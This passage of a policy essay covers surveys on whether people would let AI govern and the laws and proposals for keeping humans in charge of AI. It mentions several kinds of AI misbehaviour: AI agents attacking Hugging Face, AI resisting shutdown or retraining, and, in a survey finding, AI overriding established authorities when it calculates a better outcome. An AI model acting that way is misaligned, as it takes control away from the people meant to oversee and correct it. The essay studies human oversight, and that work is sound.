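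Even 37 per cent may be too high for the general public. The ninth round recruited people through Prolific, a paid online panel, and 67 per cent of the participants were under 35. In IE University's 2021 poll, over 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it.

### Why support for AI may reflect distrust of politicians

People who say AI would decide better than politicians may think highly of AI or poorly of politicians. IE University's own researchers favoured the second explanation. TechCentral reported that Diego Rubio linked the 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. In 2021 his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

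Other answers in the 2021 survey support them. Europeans ranked ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy, and only about a third preferred AI to a civil servant for deciding on their welfare payments or work visas. Applying existing rules seems an easier job to give a machine than writing new ones, so it is odd that more people would give AI seats in parliament. They may think better of civil servants than of politicians. The comparison is rough, though, because the welfare and visa question made people choose between a human and an AI, while the parliament question asked whether they liked a proposal.

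Distrust of politicians can't fully explain people's willingness to replace them with an algorithm. Many Britons also have a low opinion of their politicians, yet Britons were the least willing of the Europeans surveyed to make that change.

Support may also depend on which politicians are in power. *Ad Machina*, an American survey experiment, tests the hypothesis that people prefer politicians from their own party to AI, but prefer AI to politicians from the other party. If so, someone could support AI government one year and oppose it after the next election without changing her mind about AI.

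AI candidates in real elections have drawn media attention but few votes, as Gudiño-Rosero observes. In 2018, a candidate for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, promised to let AI run the city and came last of three. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman who promised to vote in Parliament as his chatbot's users wanted got 179 votes. But these candidates were outsiders offering weak systems, so their defeats are little evidence of how voters would treat an AI that had been shown to govern well.

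Poll questions about "AI" also leave out who would supply it. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 55 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Support for giving AI parliamentary seats might be much lower if the question named the company whose product would fill them.

### Administrative tasks and laws

People are more willing to let AI do particular jobs for the government. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) asked more than 3,000 people in ten European countries (Davies, 2024) whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of decision.

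| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers to jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding on parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Opposition grows with how serious a mistake would be for the person affected. Much of the support also depends on human supervision, and people may expect more from it than it delivers. In the experiments with caseworkers and physicians, supervisors often accepted bad advice.

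All six tasks apply rules that somebody else has made, and people are much less willing to let AI make the rules. In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. While 38 per cent would use AI to help people find common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on what it found.

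One of the most widely supported explanations was that humans should make the decisions because they are "the ones affected". At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed. This is close to Walzer's view that the people who must live under laws have the right to make them.

The same attitude appears outside politics. In October 2025, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten countries whether they would prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss, and 90.3 per cent chose the human. Some respondents may have pictured the error-prone AI they know instead of a flawless one. But a majority this large suggests that better performance alone would not win most people over.

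A substantial minority disagrees. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 28 per cent said an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

### Experiments that vary who decides

Pollsters ask people to compare AI with politicians in general. In a survey experiment, researchers can describe the same decision to different people and change only who makes it.

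In Germany in 2020, Starke and Lünich compared decisions by European Union politicians, by AI, and by politicians choosing among an AI's suggestions. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, people consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate, but saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers.

British respondents hold similar views. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies in which people wanted AI to advise and to carry considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They accepted AI more readily when a decision was less ideologically charged, and thought it could improve the quality of results more than representation or the fairness of the process. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people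 in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but deeply resistant to letting machines take over democratic decisions.

A decision can seem legitimate when it isn't, but a government that most of its citizens consider illegitimate would struggle to claim that it has their consent.

Some acceptance of AI may also depend on not having thought about its drawbacks. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with 1,198 people in Britain. Each read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks:

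1. The government could become dependent on AI as its own staff lost their skills.
2. People might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively.
3. Nobody might be able to see how the AI reached its decisions.

The benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also made respondents feel less in control. Agreement that people were losing control over government decisions averaged 4.14 when humans did the work and about 4.5 when AI did it well. When any of the three risks was added, agreement rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level under human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents then wanted the state to use less AI.

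Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government could win support for AI by improving services early on, then lose it as people learned what they had given up. The experiment shows that this could happen but not that it will, because people answered right after reading about a risk and weren't told about safeguards that might have reassured them, such as a right of appeal to a human official.

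### Whether to build more powerful AI at all

A government could decide to use AI only for advice and still be overtaken by what companies build, so it also matters whether people want superintelligence to exist. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence and so has an interest in the result, polled 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it, so the figure doesn't separate people who would wait from people who would never agree. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

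An academic survey found similar views, though it did not ask about superintelligence. In December 2025, researchers asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to judge hypothetical AI policies that differed in several features at once, which shows how much each feature matters. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people generally put safety before innovation, and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies and international rules to national ones. Although the strength of these preferences varied between countries, the companies now setting the pace cannot cite public demand as a reason to hurry.

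### Whether consent could authorise AI rule

If a poll in 2040 found that 80 per cent of a country favoured government by AI, it would weaken the common objection that nobody had agreed to it. But in a poll, only a sample of people answer a hypothetical question, and their answers commit them to nothing. In a referendum, everyone could at least vote, knowing that the result counted. For the result to be real consent, voters would also need information, an alternative and a way to reverse the decision later.

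In IE University's 2024 survey, 61 per cent of Europeans said they did not know whether their government used AI to deliver public services. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers got their tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". It reports that having an AI boss had little effect on people's views about AI in government decisions, but that factual information could change those views significantly.

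Voters would need to know what powers the AI would have, who could change its instructions, and what would happen if it made a serious mistake. They would also need to hear this from someone other than the AI or its maker, since AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters. They would not need to understand how the AI worked, just as a patient can consent to an operation without knowing how to perform it.

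The ninth round of Global Dialogues shows most clearly why voters need a real alternative. In that survey, 36.6 per cent of people thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but only 3.7 per cent chose to have AI make community decisions for them. About half wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided for themselves. A referendum that offered only AI or the present government would hide that preference, and people might vote for AI only because they wanted different politicians.

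Just 8.4 per cent wanted another person to decide for them, so this result shows weaker support for human government than it first appears to. Among the people willing to let someone or something else decide, about three in ten chose AI. In a large country, nobody has time to help decide everything, so most people must delegate most decisions. They would then often have to choose between an elected politician and a machine, and AI might do much better than its 3.7 per cent suggests.

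Voters would also need to be able to withdraw their consent. People who lose an election can accept being governed by the winners partly because they may win the next one. A vote of 51 to 49 per cent for permanent AI rule would take that chance away from nearly half the voters. A five-year trial would treat the losers better, but only if the country still had the trained staff and the control of the AI's computers needed to end it.

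Many people seem to want such conditions already. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people in the sixth round of Global Dialogues, held in August 2025, accepted AI agents acting for them under "recoverable conditions", with human judgement and a way to put things right. In IE University's 2024 survey, 86.5 per cent of citizens wanted governments to get their approval before using AI for the six tasks in the table. In a small separate sample of public servants, who would have to seek that approval, only 54.5 per cent agreed.

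A referendum that met all three conditions could authorise AI to govern for a limited time, much as an election authorises a government. Most people now say they would refuse to let AI make their laws. That could change, since younger people are more open to the idea, though they may grow more cautious with age. If an informed majority came to want AI government, the remaining dispute would be about what the majority owed the minority and whether people could actually end AI government.

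## Laws and proposals: rules meant to keep people in charge

Many people in those surveys would accept AI in government only if someone supervised it and citizens could take the power back. Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules meant to guarantee this, and researchers have proposed more. The laws passed so far mainly protect people's ability to check or overturn individual decisions, and do much less to protect their ability to set an AI system's goals or to stop using it once they depend on it.

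### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in education, asylum cases and criminal justice. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's current text, *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person check for policing, border control and asylum.

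Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). The oversight duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as asylum decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

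Article 14 protects people's ability to check and reverse an AI system's outputs, but only one output at a time. A caseworker who suspects that software has wrongly refused someone benefits can overrule it, but she cannot change the goals it serves. Her right to ignore it is also of little use if her office no longer has the staff to work without it. The rule may also not cover the most political uses of AI. The high-risk list includes software that keeps an electricity supply safe, but probably not software that drafts a national energy plan.

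The Act also addresses automation bias, but weakly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the company that builds a system only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Much of the bias comes from how an organisation uses the system, which the builder does not control. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator might have to show what an unbiased person would have decided in order to prove that an overseer relied on the software too much. They suggest that the technical standards should at least refer to the latest research on the bias.

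Oversight takes staff time for every case reviewed. If a small country alone required it, AI companies might stop selling there, but few companies want to give up the EU's market of about 450 million people. The EU can therefore keep such a rule more easily than any of its members could on its own.

### The right to a human decision

Since 2018 the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. These rights let the person affected have the decision checked, and she has a strong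 reason to do so, since an applicant refused a loan will look harder for a mistake than a bank employee with 50 more files to approve.

An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. European regulators said that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

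Article 22 of the GDPR may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a wider revision of the EU's digital laws. The campaign network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Member states agreed on a position on the GDPR revision in October, but Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

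Human review makes decisions slower and sometimes worse, since a reviewer can overturn a correct decision. But every bank in the EU has to offer it, so no bank loses customers to an EU rival that doesn't.

### California's rule on firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to his office.

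Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before the employer can use it. The employee receives a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. In court, the employer must prove that it followed these rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

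According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), reviewers must provide their own evidence. But the statute also lets them use the data behind the software's output, which is a serious weakness when the data do not show what the software assumes. An Australian official who checked a Robodebt notice against the annual tax record behind it would have found the same false debt.

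Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Legislators weakened the new bill too. Earlier drafts let workers sue for damages, but the final digest leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors (legislative record in CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that broke the law in firing 1,000 people might pay $500,000. A large company could treat that as a cost of automation, though courts can order other remedies.

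Like the European rules, this one protects people's ability to check the system and lets whoever runs it set the goals. An employer could probably follow it even if its rivals did not, because firings are rare enough that a few extra hours matter little. A similar rule would be much harder to keep for decisions a company makes thousands of times a day, such as assigning shifts, and the new law does not cover those.

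### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not define human control.

It protects people's power to make a single decision. But a president with only minutes to decide would depend on the warning systems. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged this to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer whose AI had given no false alarms in 20 years might find it much harder to trust his own reasoning.

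Keeping people in control slows a nuclear launch, but each country gains from the other's delay. Each also has submarines that could strike back after a surprise attack, so it loses little by waiting for a person to decide. This makes the commitment unusually easy to keep, but it would be harder for drones or cyberattacks, where a few seconds can decide who wins.

### Green's objection to human oversight

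The European and Californian laws rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies of this kind and argues that people are unable to do the checking expected of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision. If the system harms someone, the agency and the system's vendor can blame that official, who may have lacked the time or information to disagree.

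The experiments with caseworkers and physicians support Green's view of what people can do, and the Dutch benefits affair supports his view of how agencies use human review. In the Dutch case, an official reviewed each family the model flagged as high-risk but was not told why it had been flagged.

A defender of oversight can reply that organisations have often designed it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design and recommends varying it with the stakes. People would approve some actions, monitor others as they happen, and decide cases themselves when a lot of money or a vulnerable person is involved. The paper also says the responsible person must be able to understand and influence the system. This approach would direct people's limited attention to the cases where it matters most, but it would not enable them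 to catch the mistakes of a system that knows far more than they do.

People may also be worth keeping in charge for reasons other than accuracy. A worker can tell a manager that she missed her shifts because her child was in hospital, and the manager can decide to make an exception. He needs the authority to overrule the system to do this, but he doesn't need to predict absences better than it does.

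Green would keep people overseeing algorithms, but he wants an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its overseers can do their job, and win public approval. People would then decide whether to use the system as well as check its decisions. This process might have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had to publicly defend income averaging, which their own lawyers thought was unlawful. It could also add months to every project, and a system that changes several times a year would soon differ from the one the public had approved. A welfare office could accept that delay because it has no competitors, but an army with rivals might not.

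### The rules that companies write for their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also try to keep people in control through rules for the models themselves. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives very high priority to Claude not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI at this stage of its development. Claude may object to a task and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic expects to give its models more independence as it comes to trust them. It considers giving AI irrevocable power a much larger step and wants to avoid it for now.

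Claude should also refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. Like Alexander's AI soldiers, Claude would have to judge who was acting legitimately. If Anthropic's leaders tried to seize power, Claude's refusal might not last, because it would still have to accept retraining and they could train it to cooperate.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then the user's. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI states that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. It rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. It also instructs them not to pursue goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

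Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec mainly protect people's ability to check and reverse what AI does. However, they only describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the Model Spec did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. The companies can also rewrite the rules whenever they like, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some models the company trains for specialised uses. A model that refuses more requests will sometimes be less useful. This probably loses a company little money while most customers never ask for anything its rules forbid, but a government that wanted an obedient military AI could buy one from a rival.

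### Who writes the rules, and who checks the companies

A small group of Anthropic employees, led by the philosopher Amanda Askell, wrote most of the current constitution. The company's 2023 exercise with around 1,000 Americans produced an experimental model. One principle from the exercise, about disability rights, later became part of the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec and made some changes as a result.

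Obsolete calls such exercises little more than "dressed up 'market research'", because the companies decide what to do with the answers. A company could meet part of this objection by promising to adopt any change that two-thirds of a randomly chosen assembly approved. This would give the public some real power over a model's goals. The process would take months, and the assembly might make a rule worse. The company could also break its promise if the assembly demanded a change that would drive away customers.

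It is also unclear how much the public should decide. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that because reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can justify a model's values just by showing they are correct. Public approval might justify them instead, but Steingrüber and Baum find problems with relying on the public alone and suggest combining public input with expert judgement. For example, the public could say what matters in a decision, and experts could add considerations it had missed. The paper also calls for safeguards against AI monopolies, so that someone who objects to one model's values can switch to another.

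Outside evaluators give the public some information that doesn't come directly from the companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. METR's investigation at Anthropic showed both how useful such access can be and how much a company can still keep from the public. Evaluators improve oversight, but they can't stop a release unless they are given that power. Letting them warn a regulator without the company's permission would help. The main drawbacks for a company are the staff time evaluators take up and the risk of leaks, so it could probably keep them even if its rivals had none.

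On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. President Trump said the companies would "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. TechRadar reported that the agreement was "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, so a company could quietly drop its promise without paying a fine. Audits cost little compared with training a model, so a company could also easily keep its promise even if the others did not. The accord could improve checks inside the companies, but it gives the public no say over their goals.

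### Letting legislatures set the goals

Rules that keep people more fully in charge tend to have bigger drawbacks. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, wants people to be able to take part in and contest the decisions of every major system that affects communal life. He accepts slower work and occasional gridlock as "the price of freedom". How much delay and gridlock a country or company can tolerate depends partly on what its competitors do.

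A legislature could protect people's power over goals by voting on the numbers an AI's plan depends on, such as the acceptable hours of power shortage, before the AI starts work. Britain already does something similar with greenhouse gases. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period, Parliament votes on the limit the government proposes, and the committee reports every year on progress. A clear goal set by the legislature is also one of Tucker's conditions for delegating power.

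Legislators could lose power while continuing to vote. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) warns that legislators will give up their own power if their offices use AI mainly to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into bills. Those who use it to listen to constituents and develop their own positions could become stronger.

A vote on goals may take months, and legislators may choose worse numbers than the AI would. But a country could keep this rule on its own, because most goals need changing only every few years. For emergencies, such as a sudden gas shortage, the legislature could set priorities in advance.

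### Rival AI advisers

A government could ask AI systems from different developers for separate plans, then have each system criticise the others' plans. Ministers would have more real options and a better chance of noticing a mistake. Aircraft designers use the same principle. The Airbus A320 has flight-control computers from different manufacturers, with different software, so that one programming error is less likely to disable them all.

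Different developers can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each program. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A government would therefore need to test its AI advisers on past decisions with known results and measure how often they make the same errors.

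Using three systems costs more than using one, and someone has to resolve their disagreements. The extra expense is small for an energy plan worth billions, but a trading firm that competes in fractions of a second could not wait for a debate. A country could follow the rule on its own as long as several developers would sell to it.

### Expiry dates

A legislature can also put an expiry date on any power it gives to an AI. The power then lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to repeal it. Britain has long treated its army this way. The Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament still has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years.

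Parliament always renews the army's authority because no government wants to be without an army. It might be just as reluctant to give up an AI that ran the electricity grid. An expiry date protects people's ability to reverse a decision only if they could manage without the AI, with another system ready or enough trained people to take over. The legislature could require a test of that replacement before each renewal.

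Suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end in five years, and preparing a replacement costs money even if nobody uses it. A country could usually afford this, because the service continues while legislators debate its renewal. A company might be tempted to cut spending on the replacement first if a competitor lowered its prices.

### Regular decisions without AI

People could keep the skills they need to check or replace an AI by regularly making some decisions without it. The United States Naval Academy resumed teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

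Suppose an AI is right in 99 per cent of cases and a ministry's staff in 90 per cent. If the staff decide 50 of every 1,000 cases alone, the expected number of mistakes rises from 10 to 14.5. The ministry could limit the harm by choosing cases where mistakes are minor and easy to correct. It could also have staff write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, but act on the AI's. That would take time without adding mistakes, but people may try less hard when their answers do not count.

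A public agency could keep such a rule as long as voters accepted the extra cost. A company with close competitors would find it harder, because following the rule slows its work now and may only help in an emergency years later.

### Limits on the pace of development

All these rules would work better if AI improved more slowly, because researchers would have time to test whether overseers could do their job. Amodei argues in his essay that the ability to slow AI progress would let safety research catch up. But a delay could also do great harm by postponing any medicines or cheap energy that better AI might produce.

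A pause is the hardest of the proposals for a company to adopt alone. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a company that stops for six months will find that its rivals' systems can finish tasks about three times as long as its own can. Companies have paused for weeks, but a much longer pause would probably require an agreement. Rivals who agreed to slow down might break competition law, so governments would have to permit the agreement or impose a limit themselves. The largest training runs need huge data centres and advanced chips that few factories can make, which would help inspectors. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a company that made progress with better algorithms on the chips it already had.

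Governments would also have to decide who sets the limit. Obsolete asks whether any public would choose to let AI improve itself in a citizens' assembly or a national referendum. Such a vote would give people a say over whether to build more powerful AI at all. But a referendum in one country would bind only companies under that country's jurisdiction, and a company that opposed the result might move its research abroad.
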